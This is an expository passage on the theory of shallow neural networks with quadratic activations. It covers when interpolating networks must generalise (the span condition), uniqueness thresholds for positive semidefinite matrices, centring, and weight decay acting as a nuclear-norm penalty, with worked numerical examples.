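Soltanolkotabi and colleagues proved that their network, which has signed output weights, can fit arbitrary labels on random inputs when the number of examples lies between d and a constant times d², whereas a network whose output weights all equal 1 cannot fit even one negative label. This restriction helps when the labels come from a teacher that obeys it. In *The Nuclear Route*, Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) calculated the test error for noisy labels from a teacher of width d/5. When S could be any symmetric matrix, the test error peaked at about d²/2 examples, roughly the number of free entries in S, and the peak grew without bound as the weight decay shrank to zero. Requiring S to be positive semidefinite moved the peak to fewer examples and kept its height finite.

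Erba and colleagues and Girardin and colleagues also centre the activation. Each unit outputs (w_j·x)² − ‖w_j‖², and for standard Gaussian inputs ‖w_j‖² is exactly the average of (w_j·x)², so the output averages zero. To see the effect on the whole network, let xxᵀ be the d-by-d matrix with entries x_ax_b. The ordinary network computes xᵀSx = tr(S xxᵀ). The subtracted terms add up to tr S, so the centred network computes

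f(x) = xᵀSx − tr S = tr(S(xxᵀ − I))

Centring replaces xxᵀ with xxᵀ − I, and the output is still linear in S. The available matrices and the limit on their rank are unchanged, but the output can now be negative. At x = 0, for example, it is −tr S. Centring removes a large constant that would otherwise dominate the labels. If d = 100 and S* is the identity matrix, the uncentred labels average 100 with a standard deviation of only about 14. Centring also simplifies the test error by removing the (tr A)² term, which came from the mean of xᵀAx, and leaving 2 tr(A²) for Gaussian inputs.

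### Why study networks that square their input?

Practitioners rarely use quadratic activations, as Du and Lee (2018) acknowledge in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*. Researchers give several reasons for studying them anyway, some better than others.

One reason to study quadratic networks is that a square can help approximate other activations. For small z, a smooth activation σ(z) is close to σ(0) + σ′(0)z + ½σ″(0)z², where the square is the first nonlinear term. This is weak support for the quadratic network, which drops the linear term, and the approximation fails when z is large. The expansion does not apply to the ReLU, which has no second derivative at zero.

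Another reason is that stacked quadratic layers can approximate more common networks. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, proved that a network of quadratic units can approximate any network of sigmoid units (a smooth S-shaped activation) with bounded weights, to any accuracy, on inputs whose coordinates are at most 1 in size. The quadratic network has to be deeper and larger, but its depth grows only about logarithmically with the weight bound. The theorem concerns deep networks, so it has little bearing on those with a single hidden layer. Livni and colleagues also used the same trick as the passage from W to S, since a network with a fixed number of quadratic layers computes a polynomial, and its output is linear in the polynomial's coefficients. The number of coefficients rises steeply with depth, so this is impractical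 beyond very shallow networks.

A stronger reason is the link to established problems. When the teacher has one hidden unit, each label is (w*·x)², which gives the size of w*·x but not its sign. Recovering w* from such data is phase retrieval, a problem that also arises in imaging, where a detector records the intensity of a wave but loses its phase. With a wider teacher, each label is a known linear combination of the entries of an unknown matrix S*, and recovering a matrix from such measurements is matrix sensing. Its theory is particularly well developed for matrices of low rank, which here means teachers with few hidden units. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (Li, Ma and Zhang, 2017) proves results on gradient descent for matrix sensing and then adapts the method to quadratic networks.

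Attention heads, the parts of a language model that compute how much each word should draw on the others, have a similar structure. A head scores a pair of inputs using the product of two trained weight matrices, and the number of rows in those matrices limits the rank of the product, just as width limits the rank of S. Girardin and colleagues cite calculations for a single head in which the test error follows the same scaling laws as in the quadratic network, provided the matrices have at least d rows.

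The model also differs from the random-unit networks that Belkin and colleagues analysed, whose hidden weights are fixed, because a quadratic network trains its hidden weights and so learns its own features. It is in one sense linear regression on the products x_ax_b, but with limits on S, and weight decay on W penalises the trace of S, whereas ordinary ridge regression penalises the squares of the entries of S.

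This simplicity comes with a narrow range of functions. A quadratic network gives x and −x the same output, so if the pixel values are centred on zero, it gives a photograph and its negative the same output. It also cannot represent a cubic term or a threshold, and according to Erba and colleagues, any such part of the true function acts like noise in the labels. The finite limit on useful width is also specific to polynomial activations. Venturi and colleagues proved that for essentially any other activation in use, including the ReLU, a network can always represent more functions if it is made wide enough. The exact results also mostly assume independent random inputs, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated. Girardin and colleagues do not expect the exact rates they derive to carry over to realistic deep networks.

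## When must every interpolating quadratic network generalise, whatever its width?

Suppose a quadratic teacher labels the training inputs without noise. Gamarnik and colleagues proved in 2019 that if those inputs satisfy one condition, every quadratic network that interpolates the labels has zero test error. The condition concerns only the inputs, so it doesn't depend on the student's width or the training method. They also showed that random inputs satisfy it with probability one when there are at least d(d + 1)/2 of them, which is 5,050 for inputs of 100 numbers. With even one fewer example, if the teacher's matrix has full rank, some networks that fit the data perfectly make wrong predictions on new inputs.

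### Why a perfect fit can leave only one function

Let the teacher have matrix S* and the student matrix S, and let A = S* − S, as in the formula for the test error. The teacher's output at x_i is x_iᵀS*x_i and the student's is x_iᵀSx_i. If the student interpolates, these agree, so

x_iᵀAx_i = 0 for every training input x_i

We get xᵀAx by multiplying the matching entries of A and xxᵀ and adding up the results. This is the ordinary dot product of the two matrices, each written out as a list of numbers, and we call the matrices orthogonal when it is zero. So a student interpolates exactly when A is orthogonal to x_ix_iᵀ for every training input x_i.

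The span condition holds when every symmetric d-by-d matrix is a weighted sum of x₁x₁ᵀ, …, x_nx_nᵀ. Since A is symmetric, the condition guarantees that there are numbers c₁, …, c_n with

A = c₁x₁x₁ᵀ + … + c_nx_nx_nᵀ

Taking the dot product of each side with A gives the sum of the squares of A's entries on the left. On the right, it gives a sum of terms c_i x_iᵀAx_i, each of which is zero. Every entry of A is therefore zero, so S = S*. The student then agrees with the teacher at every possible input, not just on average. This is the first half of Theorem 2.10 in the paper by Gamarnik and colleagues.

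The proof uses only two facts about the student: it fits the labels perfectly, and its matrix is symmetric and d by d. The second is true at every width, so the proof applies equally to a student with 10,000 hidden units and one with d. A student whose width is less than the rank of S* cannot produce S*, so it cannot fit the labels perfectly. The proof also doesn't depend on how the weights were found, so gradient descent, random guessing and a calculation by hand would all give the same function if they reached a perfect fit.

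The proof also does not need S to be positive semidefinite, so it covers students with negative output weights. For the centred activation, xxᵀ − I replaces xxᵀ and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

The sum of the squared hidden weights equals the trace of S, so when S = S* every interpolating student also has the same sum of squared weights as the teacher, whatever its width. The usual explanation of why wide networks generalise is that training favours interpolators with small weights. That preference makes no difference here, because all the interpolators have the same sum of squared weights.

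### How many random inputs are enough

A symmetric d-by-d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, so it takes at least d(d + 1)/2 matrices to span the space of such matrices. Theorem 2.12 shows that d(d + 1)/2 random inputs are enough, provided they are drawn independently from a distribution with a joint density, which means that an input has probability zero of landing on any given surface of zero volume.

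To see why, suppose we add the inputs one at a time and the matrices so far do not span all symmetric matrices. Then some non-zero symmetric matrix B is orthogonal to all of them. The next matrix xxᵀ can lie in their span only if xᵀBx = 0. This is a quadratic equation in the d coordinates of x, and some x violate it because B is non-zero, so its solutions have zero volume. With two coordinates, for instance, they form at most two lines through the origin. A random x misses them with probability one, so each new input adds a dimension to the span until it contains every symmetric matrix. The same argument works for the centred activation, with the equation xᵀBx = tr B.

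Theorem 2.13 combines the two results. If there are at least d(d + 1)/2 such inputs and the labels are noiseless, then with probability one over the draw of the inputs, every interpolating student has zero test error. The coordinates need not be Gaussian or even independent.

*Stationary Points of a Shallow Neural Network with Quadratic Activations*, the journal version of the paper, stresses that one can check the span condition before any training. The check needs no labels. It uses a table with one row for each input, containing the products x_a x_b with a ≤ b, and the condition holds exactly when the table has rank d(d + 1)/2.

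The required number of examples grows with the square of the input size. Inputs of 10 numbers require 55 examples. The MNIST training set is about five times too small. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, so the requirement is 4,720,128 examples, about 94 times the 50,000 training images.

### A case small enough to do by hand

For inputs with two coordinates, a teacher whose two hidden units have weights (1, 1) and (1, 0) computes (x₁ + x₂)² + x₁² = 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂². Its matrix S* has diagonal entries 2 and 1, and both off-diagonal entries are 1. Since d = 2, three examples should be enough.

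Let the training inputs be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with labels 2, 1 and 5. The student computes px₁² + 2sx₁x₂ + rx₂², where p and r are the diagonal entries of its matrix and s is the off-diagonal entry. The first example gives p = 2 and the second gives r = 1. The third gives p + 2s + r = 5, so s = 1, and the student's matrix equals the teacher's.

A student of width 2 might reach this matrix with the teacher's own weights, or with (√2, 1/√2) and (0, 1/√2). A student of width 50 could have 25 units with weights (0.2, 0.2) and 25 with weights (0.2, 0). All of these students compute the same function, and the squared weights in each add up to 3. A student with a single unit of weights (u, v) cannot fit the data, because it would need u² = 2 and v² = 1, which makes (u + v)² about 5.83 or 0.17 instead of the required 5.

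Without the third example, the other two still give p = 2 and r = 1 but do not constrain s. The only remaining restriction is that the student's matrix must be positive semidefinite, which here means −√2 ≤ s ≤ √2. The student's output differs from the teacher's by 2(1 − s)x₁x₂. For standard Gaussian inputs the average of (x₁x₂)² is 1, so the test error is 4(1 − s)².

| Student width | Values of s that fit both examples | Smallest test error | Largest test error |
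|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −√2 and √2 only | 0.69 | 23.3 |
| 2 | every value from −√2 to √2 | 0 | 23.3 |
| 50 | every value from −√2 to √2 | 0 | 23.3 |

A predictor that ignores the input and always outputs the average label, 3, has a test error of 14. The worst interpolators have a higher error than this, and the student with one hidden unit can be one of them. A matrix of rank one needs s² = 2, so this student fits the data only at the two ends of the interval. Its narrow width therefore rules out the perfect interpolator but not the worst one.

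This also holds in more than two dimensions. Suppose there are fewer than d(d + 1)/2 examples, and that d of the inputs are linearly independent, which keeps the set of interpolating matrices bounded. The test error is a convex function of S, so its largest value over that set occurs at an extreme point, meaning a matrix that is not midway between two others in the set. An interpolating matrix of full rank cannot be extreme, because the span condition fails and some non-zero symmetric B is therefore orthogonal to every x_ix_iᵀ. Adding or subtracting a small multiple of B preserves the fit and creates no negative eigenvalue. The extreme points thus have rank at most d − 1, so a student with d − 1 hidden units can already have the largest test error of any interpolator, and extra width cannot raise that maximum.

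### What goes wrong with fewer examples

Conversely, the second half of Theorem 2.10 shows that if the span condition fails and S* has full rank, then at every width of at least d, some student fits all the examples but differs from the teacher. Theorem 2.13 gives a lower bound on how wrong such a student can be.

The proof starts from a non-zero symmetric matrix B orthogonal to every x_ix_iᵀ. We can assume that B has a negative eigenvalue, changing its sign if necessary. For every t ≥ 0, the matrix S* + tB gives the correct labels on the training inputs, because x_iᵀBx_i = 0. At t = 0 every eigenvalue is positive, and for large t at least one is negative, so there is a first t at which the smallest eigenvalue reaches zero. The matrix S at that t is positive semidefinite, so for every width of d or more, some student has S as its Gram matrix.

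To bound the test error, let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of S*, and let v be a vector of length 1 with Sv = 0. Then vᵀ(S* − S)v = vᵀS*v, which is at least λ. So A = S* − S has an eigenvalue of at least λ, and the squares of its entries add up to at least λ². For standard Gaussian inputs the test error is (tr A)² + 2 tr(A²), and hence at least 2λ². For inputs with independent, mean-zero coordinates in general, the formula from the previous section gives each squared off-diagonal entry of A a coefficient of 2μ₂² and each squared diagonal entry a coefficient of μ₄ − μ₂², plus a trace term that is never negative. The bound becomes

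test error ≥ min{μ₄ − μ₂², 2μ₂²} · λ²

where μ₂ and μ₄ are again the averages of the square and the fourth power of a coordinate. When every coordinate is +1 or −1, μ₄ − μ₂² is zero and the bound disappears. That is as it should be, since for such inputs two different matrices can produce identical outputs.

The bound shows that the harm is real but often gives little idea of its size. For the two-dimensional teacher, λ is about 0.38 and the bound is 0.29, while the worst interpolator had a test error of 23.3. If a teacher has m* hidden units with independent standard Gaussian weights, and m* is much larger than d, its matrix is close to m* times the identity. The bound is then about 2m*², and the variance of the labels is about 2dm*², so for 100-dimensional inputs the bound is only about 1% of the variance. With exactly d hidden units, the smallest eigenvalue of a random teacher is typically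 of order 1/d, and the bound is negligible.

The converse also shows that a network can reach zero training error without generalising. *Stationary Points of a Shallow Neural Network with Quadratic Activations* compares this result with one by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues, who showed that gradient descent can fit a quadratic teacher's labels from any starting point when the number of examples lies between d and a small constant times d². That whole range is below d(d + 1)/2, so although gradient descent can reach zero training error there, some networks that fit the same data generalise badly.

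The requirement that S* have full rank matters because, when the teacher has fewer than d hidden units, the rule that S can have no negative eigenvalues may leave only one interpolating matrix after far fewer examples. Erba and colleagues and *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) both work out where the solution becomes unique under this rule.

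### When the training error is small but not zero

Training stops when the error is small, not exactly zero, so the theorem would be of limited use if it failed as soon as the error was slightly above zero. Near the threshold, it can be almost that fragile.

Suppose the third input in the two-dimensional teacher example is (1, 0.01) instead of (1, 1), so that its label is 2.0201. The span condition still holds, so the only perfect fit is the teacher's own function. But a student with p = 2, r = 1 and s = 0 gets the first two labels exactly right and predicts 2.0001 for the third. Its training error is about 0.00013, while its test error is 4. The training error is so small because (1, 0.01) is close to (1, 0), where the label doesn't depend on s. With the original third input, the same student would have predicted 3 instead of 5, and its training error would have been 1.33.

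The general relation works in the same way. The training error is the average of (x_iᵀAx_i)² over the examples. Let γ be the smallest value this average takes among symmetric matrices A whose squared entries add up to 1. The span condition holds exactly when γ is positive. For any student, the squared entries of A then add up to at most the training error divided by γ. Since (tr A)² is at most d times tr(A²), we get for standard Gaussian inputs

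test error ≤ (d + 2)/γ × training error

As the number of examples grows, γ approaches 2. With just enough examples to satisfy the span condition, γ may be very small, as it is for the input (1, 0.01).

Gamarnik and colleagues prove that, given enough random examples, a student with small training error has a matrix close to the teacher's and therefore a small test error. To control the quantity that γ measures, they use a result of Emschwiller and colleagues on the products of random input coordinates. Their proof requires at least d¹⁸ examples, and the exponent grows with a constant in its assumptions. For inputs of 10 numbers, that is at least a billion billion examples, whereas an exact fit needs 55.

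The large exponent probably reflects the method of proof more than a real need for that much data. The journal version acknowledges that an analysis of matrix sensing by Qin and colleagues appears to depend more favourably on the dimension. But it adds that this analysis only guarantees a small training error, and that it is unclear whether the recovered matrix is also close to the true one. So the exact theorem has a sharp threshold, but the version that applies to real training runs requires more data than anyone could collect for all but the smallest inputs.

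### Is this really overparametrisation?

The earlier student with 10,000 hidden units, trained on 6,000 inputs of 100 numbers, has a million weights, and by the theorem every perfect fit generalises perfectly. This does not contradict the classical warning against large models, because fitting the data means solving 6,000 linear equations in the 5,050 free entries of S, and there is only one solution.

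*Avoiding Spurious Local Minima in Deep Quadratic Networks* (2020) supports this objection by observing that, with as many hidden units as inputs, training reduces to linear regression on the products of input coordinates. One can solve the regression first and then compute the weights from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. Under classical statistics, linear regression should work well when it has more independent equations than unknowns.

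A more serious objection is that extra width lets networks with most other activations fit arbitrary labels. *Interpolation property of shallow neural networks* proves that an overparametrised two-layer network can fit any data set unless its activation is a polynomial of low degree. *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations* (2023) shows that, for activations that are not polynomials or are polynomials of high enough degree, about 2n(1 + 2/d) trainable parameters suffice to fit arbitrary labels on almost every set of n inputs of d numbers each. For 6,000 inputs of 100 numbers, that is 12,240 parameters. The quadratic student has a million weights but cannot fit random labels on the same inputs, because that would mean solving 6,000 unrelated equations with only 5,050 unknowns.

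The image networks that Zhang and colleagues trained were puzzling because they could fit random labels perfectly, yet generalised when trained on the true ones. No quadratic network can do both at a sample size where the theorem applies, because the theorem holds only when there are too many examples for the network to fit random labels perfectly.

Emschwiller and colleagues, who include all three people behind the 2019 theorem, largely accept this account but draw a different conclusion. They call it "misleading" to measure a wide network by its number of hidden units. They argue that a better measure is the number of coefficients in a polynomial regression that reproduces what the network computes, which does not depend on width. For one hidden layer and an activation of degree two that may include linear and constant terms, this number is 1 + d + d(d + 1)/2, or 5,151 for inputs of 100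 numbers. They prove the corresponding theorem for polynomial activations of any degree, again with a threshold that does not depend on width. They think this partly reconciles the good behaviour of wide networks with classical statistics.

They also caution that a measure based on a network's weights may still describe it better when the network is narrow compared with the input dimension. The quadratic case is consistent with this. For a student with 10 hidden units and 100-dimensional inputs, S has only 955 free parameters, far fewer than the 5,050 in the regression count.

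The objection and the reply are compatible. The reply is right that extra width does not raise the number of examples needed. Baum and Haussler's rule of thumb of ten examples per weight would require ten million examples for the student, and more for every hidden unit added, but 5,050 are enough at any width. The theorem still does not explain why networks generalise when they could have fitted anything, because it applies only when there are at least as many examples as coefficients. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have fewer examples than a quadratic network of full width has coefficients. There the converse applies, and any explanation of good test error has to involve which of the many interpolators training finds.

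### What the theorem assumes

The labels must be free of noise. If each label contains a small random error and there are more than d(d + 1)/2 examples, there are more equations than unknowns, and with probability one no matrix satisfies them all. A quadratic student then cannot interpolate at any width, so the theorem is still true but never applies. With exactly d(d + 1)/2 examples, a single symmetric matrix fits the noisy labels, but it differs from S*, and a student with unit output weights can represent it only if it has no negative eigenvalue.

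The teacher must be quadratic too. If it also computes a cubic term, for example, then in general no quadratic student can match its labels once there are more examples than free entries in S. The teacher can have any width, because the guarantee of generalisation makes no assumption about the rank of S*. That rank matters only for the converse.

Real inputs may fail the span condition however many there are. Some pixels at the edge of MNIST images are black in every training image, so every product involving them is zero and the data don't determine the matching entries of S. If those pixels are also black in new images, the undetermined entries never affect a prediction. The theorem no longer guarantees agreement at every possible input, but the test error can still be zero.

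Inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1 never satisfy the condition either, because the diagonal of xxᵀ is always the same. Emschwiller and colleagues cover such inputs with a separate argument, which guarantees zero test error at any width but requires more than C·d⁴⁸ examples, where the constant C depends on the input distribution.

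## With fewer examples, which interpolating networks remain and which does weight decay choose?

The results here are for labels without noise. When every output weight is 1, S has no negative eigenvalues, so a single interpolator can remain with far fewer than d(d + 1)/2 examples. The reduction is largest for narrow teachers and depends heavily on whether the activation is centred. When several interpolators remain, weight decay selects one with small weights, which can be the teacher's own function even though others fit the data equally well.

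### Uniqueness with plain squares

If the teacher's weights are all zero, every label is 0. A student that outputs (w₁·x)² + … + (w_m·x)² fits such a label only if every w_j·x is 0. Once the inputs include d linearly independent vectors, where d is the input dimension, all the student's weights must be zero. When d = 100, 100 such examples leave a single interpolator, whereas the span condition requires 5,050.

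Sarao Mannelli and colleagues prove that, for a teacher with one hidden unit and Gaussian inputs, if n/d is at most 2, the probability that a positive semidefinite matrix other than the teacher's fits the labels tends to 1 in the limit of large d. Under the same conditions, if n/d is above 2, there is a positive probability that only the teacher's matrix fits.

The proof uses the difference C = S − S*. Because S* has only one non-zero eigenvalue, C has at most one negative eigenvalue. If it has none, d examples force C to be zero, as with the zero teacher. If it has one, the equations x_iᵀCx_i = 0 place every input on the surface of a double cone with an elliptical cross-section. Changing the sign of some inputs, which preserves these equations, puts them all on the same half of the cone. That surface curves outwards, so no input can be a positive combination of the others, and each must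 be an edge of the convex cone they span. But a 1967 result by Cover and Efron gives only about 2d edges on average when n is above 2d, so some inputs are not edges and no such C exists.

One step of this proof is weak. It shows that a second interpolator can exist only if every input is an edge, but the conclusion that one does exist below 2d also needs that condition to be sufficient. Simulations roughly support the predicted threshold of n/d = 2 − 1/d, with estimates of 1.6, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.4 for d = 4, 8, 16 and 32. However, the estimates were still rising at d = 32, where the prediction sits at the lower edge of the 95% interval (2.0 to 2.8).

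For wider teachers, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues conjecture a threshold of

n = d(m* + 1) − m*(m* + 1)/2

as long as m* is below d. They start from the d(d + 1)/2 unknowns in S. The teacher ignores d − m* directions, and S cannot have a negative eigenvalue on those directions. With the zero teacher, the ban on negative eigenvalues removed d(d − 1)/2 unknowns, so here they subtract (d − m*)(d − m* − 1)/2. For d = 1,000 and m* = 200, the formula gives 180,900 examples. They call the argument heuristic, and conference reviewers of the paper by Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also objected that only the one-unit case had a proof. Simulations with d = 4, 8 and 16 agreed with the formula.

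Roddenberry, Segarra and Kyrillidis (2020), in *Rank-One Measurements of Low-Rank PSD Matrices Have Small Feasible Sets*, proved a result with a similar dependence on m*. For inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere, there is a constant C such that with more than C·m*·d examples, with high probability every interpolating student has S = S*, regardless of its width or how training found it. They do not give a value for C, and they credit Kabanava and colleagues (2016) with an earlier and stronger version. *Implicit regularization and solution uniqueness in over-parameterized matrix sensing* (2018) had already argued that ruling out negative eigenvalues could be enough to make the solution unique.

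In one experiment, Roddenberry and colleagues treated a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels as the weights of a one-unit teacher and computed 2,560 labels. A symmetric 256 by 256 matrix has 32,896 free entries, almost 13 for each label. When they looked for any symmetric matrix that fitted the labels, they recovered a noisy version of the image. When they also ruled out negative eigenvalues, they recovered the image almost perfectly, without penalizing the matrix's norm.

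### Centring and ellipsoids

With the centred activation, the student outputs xᵀSx − tr S, and the zero teacher is no longer easy to identify. A student now fits the labels whenever x_iᵀSx_i = tr S for every i, which is possible with a non-zero S. This requires all the inputs to lie on the surface of one ellipsoid centred at the origin. Whether random points allow this is known as the ellipsoid fitting problem. For Gaussian points in high dimensions, such an ellipsoid exists for up to about d²/4 points, but not for more. (The network problem also ties the ellipsoid's size to tr S, but this adds only one equation to about d²/4.) For 100-dimensional inputs, it therefore takes about 2,500 examples to rule out every non-zero student, compared with 100 for plain squares.

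This affects every other teacher too. Suppose E is a non-zero matrix of this kind, so its centred output is zero on all the training inputs. Then S* + tE fits the teacher's labels for every t ≥ 0, but for Gaussian inputs its test error is 2t² tr(E²), which grows without limit as t increases. So with centred units and fewer than about d²/4 examples, some interpolators of width d have arbitrarily large test error.

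Erba and colleagues calculated where the last alternative to S* disappears. They assume Gaussian inputs, a teacher with independent random weights, and a large d with n/d² and k = m*/d held fixed. The uniqueness threshold is then

n/d² = (1 + 2k − k²)/4 for k below 1, and 1/2 for k of 1 or more.

They derive the formula above by a limiting argument from their main theorem, but a count like the one in the 2020 conjecture also gives it. S has about d²/2 free entries. About (d − m*)²/2 of these belong to the block on the directions that the teacher ignores, where negative eigenvalues are forbidden. In a random symmetric matrix, negative eigenvalues account for as much of the squared size as positive ones, so forbidding them counts as removing only half of the block's entries. Subtracting (d − m*)²/4 from d²/2 gives the formula. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues subtracted the whole block, (d − m*)²/2.

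For d = 1,000 and m* = 200, the uniqueness threshold is 340,000 examples. When the teacher's width is proportional to d, the formula conjectured in 2020 can fall below d²/4, the number of random labels that a network can fit. Erba and colleagues concluded that the formula is wrong for such teachers, but d²/4 is a lower bound only for centred units, and the 2020 paper used plain squares. Roddenberry and colleagues proved that a number of examples proportional to m*d is enough for plain squares, so the bound does not refute the conjecture there.

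Centring explains part of the gap. The average of xxᵀ over many Gaussian inputs is close to the identity matrix, so the average plain label is close to the teacher's trace, tr S. Every interpolator of plain labels must therefore have almost the same trace as the teacher. Centring removes this information by subtracting the teacher's trace from each label.

Even so, comparing the two models suggests that the 2020 formula is too low for wide teachers. With plain squares, rescaling an input doesn't affect whether x_iᵀAx_i is zero, so we can give every input the same squared length, d. Suppose that some S other than S* fits the centred labels and has a trace no larger than the teacher's. Adding (tr S* − tr S)/d times the identity matrix to S raises the plain output on these inputs by tr S* − tr S, so the new matrix fits the plain labels. It has no negative eigenvalues, and when m* is below d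 it differs from S*, since subtracting a positive multiple of the identity from S* would leave a negative eigenvalue. So when m* is below d, plain squares can have a unique interpolator only if every other interpolator in the centred model has a larger trace than the teacher.

For d = 1,000 and m* = 200, the calculation below puts that point at about 256,000 examples, well above the 180,900 given by the 2020 formula. The comparison assumes that a threshold derived for Gaussian inputs also holds for inputs of equal length. The small simulations could not have revealed the discrepancy, because at d = 16 and m* = 3 the formula gives 58 examples and the calculation gives about 63.

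### Weight decay as a penalty on S

Weight decay adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training error. That sum equals tr S, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, and as none of these is negative, it is the nuclear norm of S. Minimising over W therefore amounts to the following problem:

minimise (training error of S) + λ tr S, over positive semidefinite S of rank at most m

When m is at least d, the rank limit has no effect and the problem is convex. Du and Lee (2018) and Erba and colleagues both used this equivalence.

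A nuclear norm penalty favours low-rank matrices, and hence functions that a narrow network could compute. It pushes every eigenvalue towards zero with the same strength, however small the eigenvalue is, so those that contribute little to the fit become exactly zero. The ridge regression penalty hardly shrinks eigenvalues that are already small.

Suppose a centred teacher with two input coordinates has one hidden unit with weights (1, 0). It computes x₁² − 1, so the training example (2, 0) has label 3. If the student's matrix S has diagonal entries p and r and off-diagonal entry s, its output on this input is 4p − (p + r) = 3p − r. Any S with r = 3p − 3, p ≥ 1 and s² ≤ pr fits the example. The sum of the squared weights is p + r = 4p − 3, which is smallest at p = 1. There r = 0 and s = 0, and the student computes the same function as the teacher. A student with weights (√2, 0) and (0, √3)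 also fits the example, but its squared weights add up to 5 instead of 1, and its test error is 20. The error grows without limit as p increases.

That input was a lucky one. With the input (1, 1) instead, the label is 0, so weight decay would choose the network with zero weights, which fits that label. Its test error is 2, the same as always predicting the average. Any fixed amount of weight decay also shrinks the correct answer. With the lucky input and λ = 0.9, the optimal p is 0.95. The exact recovery results therefore concern the limit as λ goes to zero, where the solution is an interpolator with the smallest possible trace. With noiseless labels, that trace is never larger than the teacher's.

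### A bound without the width

Du and Lee used the link to the nuclear norm to bound the gap between training and test error. Suppose that the squared weights add up to at most M², that the inputs are standard Gaussian, and that changing a prediction by one unit changes the loss by at most L. With high probability, and up to a factor √(log d), which their general theorem includes and their Gaussian corollary drops,

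test loss − training loss ≤ constant × L M² √(d/n)

The proof measures how well the networks can fit random signs. Each input x_i gets a random sign σ_i, and the measure is the largest average of σ_i f(x_i) that a network can achieve. This average equals tr(SR), where R is the average of the matrices σ_i x_ix_iᵀ. If the trace of S is at most M², tr(SR) is largest when S puts all of its trace on the top eigenvector of R, which gives M² times the largest eigenvalue. One hidden unit is enough to do this, so when the sum of the squared weights is capped, a network with a million units fits random signs no better than a network with one. The rest of the proof bounds the largest eigenvalue of R, which does not depend on the width.

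If a network with m₀ units, each with a weight vector no longer than R₀, fits the true labels, then M² need not exceed m₀R₀². Du and Lee conclude that the number of examples needed for a gap of ε is proportional to L²R₀⁴·d·m₀²/ε². For d = 1,000, m₀ = 200 and R₀, L and ε all equal to 1, that is 40 million times an unspecified constant, whereas the span condition requires 500,500 examples. However, the bound holds without assuming a quadratic teacher, noiseless labels or a perfect fit. It does not cover the squared error directly, because the slope of that error has no upper limit.

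### The exact test error

Erba and colleagues replaced the bound with an exact value in the limit of large d. Their Theorem 1 gives the test error of every global minimum of the penalised training error, assuming centred units, Gaussian inputs, a student with m ≥ d and weight decay λ above zero. The error comes from two equations in two unknowns. The equations involve n/d², the eigenvalues of S*, the amount of label noise, and the product λ√(m/d).

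The width appears only in that last product, and it appears there because Erba and colleagues divide the network's output by √m. In their scaling, a network of width 100d with a tenth of the weight decay has the same test error as one of width d. With output weights of 1, as in the formulas above, the same λ gives the same test error at every width of d or more. This holds even when d is small, because training any student of width d or more means solving the same convex problem in S.

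The proof of the theorem first rewrites the problem in terms of S. It then replaces each matrix xxᵀ − I, after rescaling, with a symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian entries. Earlier results show that this does not change the limiting errors, because a typical output tr(S(xxᵀ − I)) is a sum of many small contributions and so is nearly Gaussian. The last step is an analysis of approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm whose fixed point is the solution of the convex problem. A few numbers track the algorithm's error from one step to the next, and their fixed point gives the two equations.

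The theorem also shows that the solution's eigenvalues are distributed as if one had added to S* a random symmetric noise matrix with eigenvalues between −2δ and 2δ, subtracted a constant from every eigenvalue of the sum, and set the negative results to zero. Here δ is one of the two unknowns. Without label noise, the test error is proportional to δ²n/d², so recovery is perfect when δ is zero. The subtraction removes most of the small eigenvalues that come only from the noise, which is how weight decay produces a low-rank matrix from a very wide network.

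To check the predictions, Erba and colleagues ran gradient descent with d = 300 and a teacher of width d/5, repeating each run with 16 teachers and training sets. The measured test errors matched the theory closely, even where they were very small. Results from a convex solver applied directly to the problem in S also matched the theory, with noisy labels and with d as small as 50.

### Perfect recovery before uniqueness

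When λ goes to zero, the theorem yields a recovery threshold, the number of noiseless examples above which the smallest-norm interpolator has zero test error. Let ρ(x) = √(4 − x²)/(2π) be the semicircle density on the interval from −2 to 2. For k = m*/d below 1, find the number c that satisfies

∫ (c − x) ρ(x) dx = c/(1 − k)

where the integral runs from −2 to c. The recovery threshold is then

n/d² = ½ − ½(1 − k)² ∫ x(x − c) ρ(x) dx

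over the same range. For k = 0.2, c is about 0.657 and the second integral about 0.764, which gives n/d² ≈ 0.2556. Erba and colleagues obtained the formula by expanding their equations for small test error, and it agrees with earlier results on recovering low-rank matrices from random measurements.

The table shows the thresholds for centred units and 1,000-dimensional inputs. The recovery and uniqueness columns are approximate because they use the formulas for large d.

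| Teacher width m* | Free numbers in S* | Recovery by smallest norm | Uniqueness | Span condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,955 | 23,100 | 255,000 | 500,500 |
| 200 | 180,100 | 255,600 | 340,000 | 500,500 |
| 500 | 375,250 | 422,200 | 437,500 | 500,500 |

When the teacher has 200 hidden units, 300,000 examples are too few to leave a single interpolator, so a student with 1,000 hidden units can have zero training error and still predict wrongly. But every interpolator other than the teacher's function has a larger sum of squared weights, so a student trained to the global minimum with vanishing weight decay has zero test error.

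The contrast is greater for the teacher with ten units. With between about 23,000 and 250,000 examples, some interpolators have arbitrarily large test error, but the smallest-norm interpolator has none.

In this range, extra width also adds bad interpolators. With 300,000 examples, a student of width 200 has 180,100 free numbers to satisfy 300,000 equations, so we would expect it to fit only with the teacher's own function. Widening it lets it fit with other functions, but the earlier argument about extreme points shows that hidden units beyond the 774th cannot raise the largest test error. The symmetric matrices that act only on the non-zero directions of an interpolating matrix of rank r have r(r + 1)/2 free entries, and if this exceeds the number of examples, the matrix cannot be an extreme point. Above about d²/4 examples, the set of interpolators is bounded, so the largest test error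 occurs at an extreme point, whose rank must satisfy r(r + 1)/2 ≤ 300,000 and is therefore at most 774.

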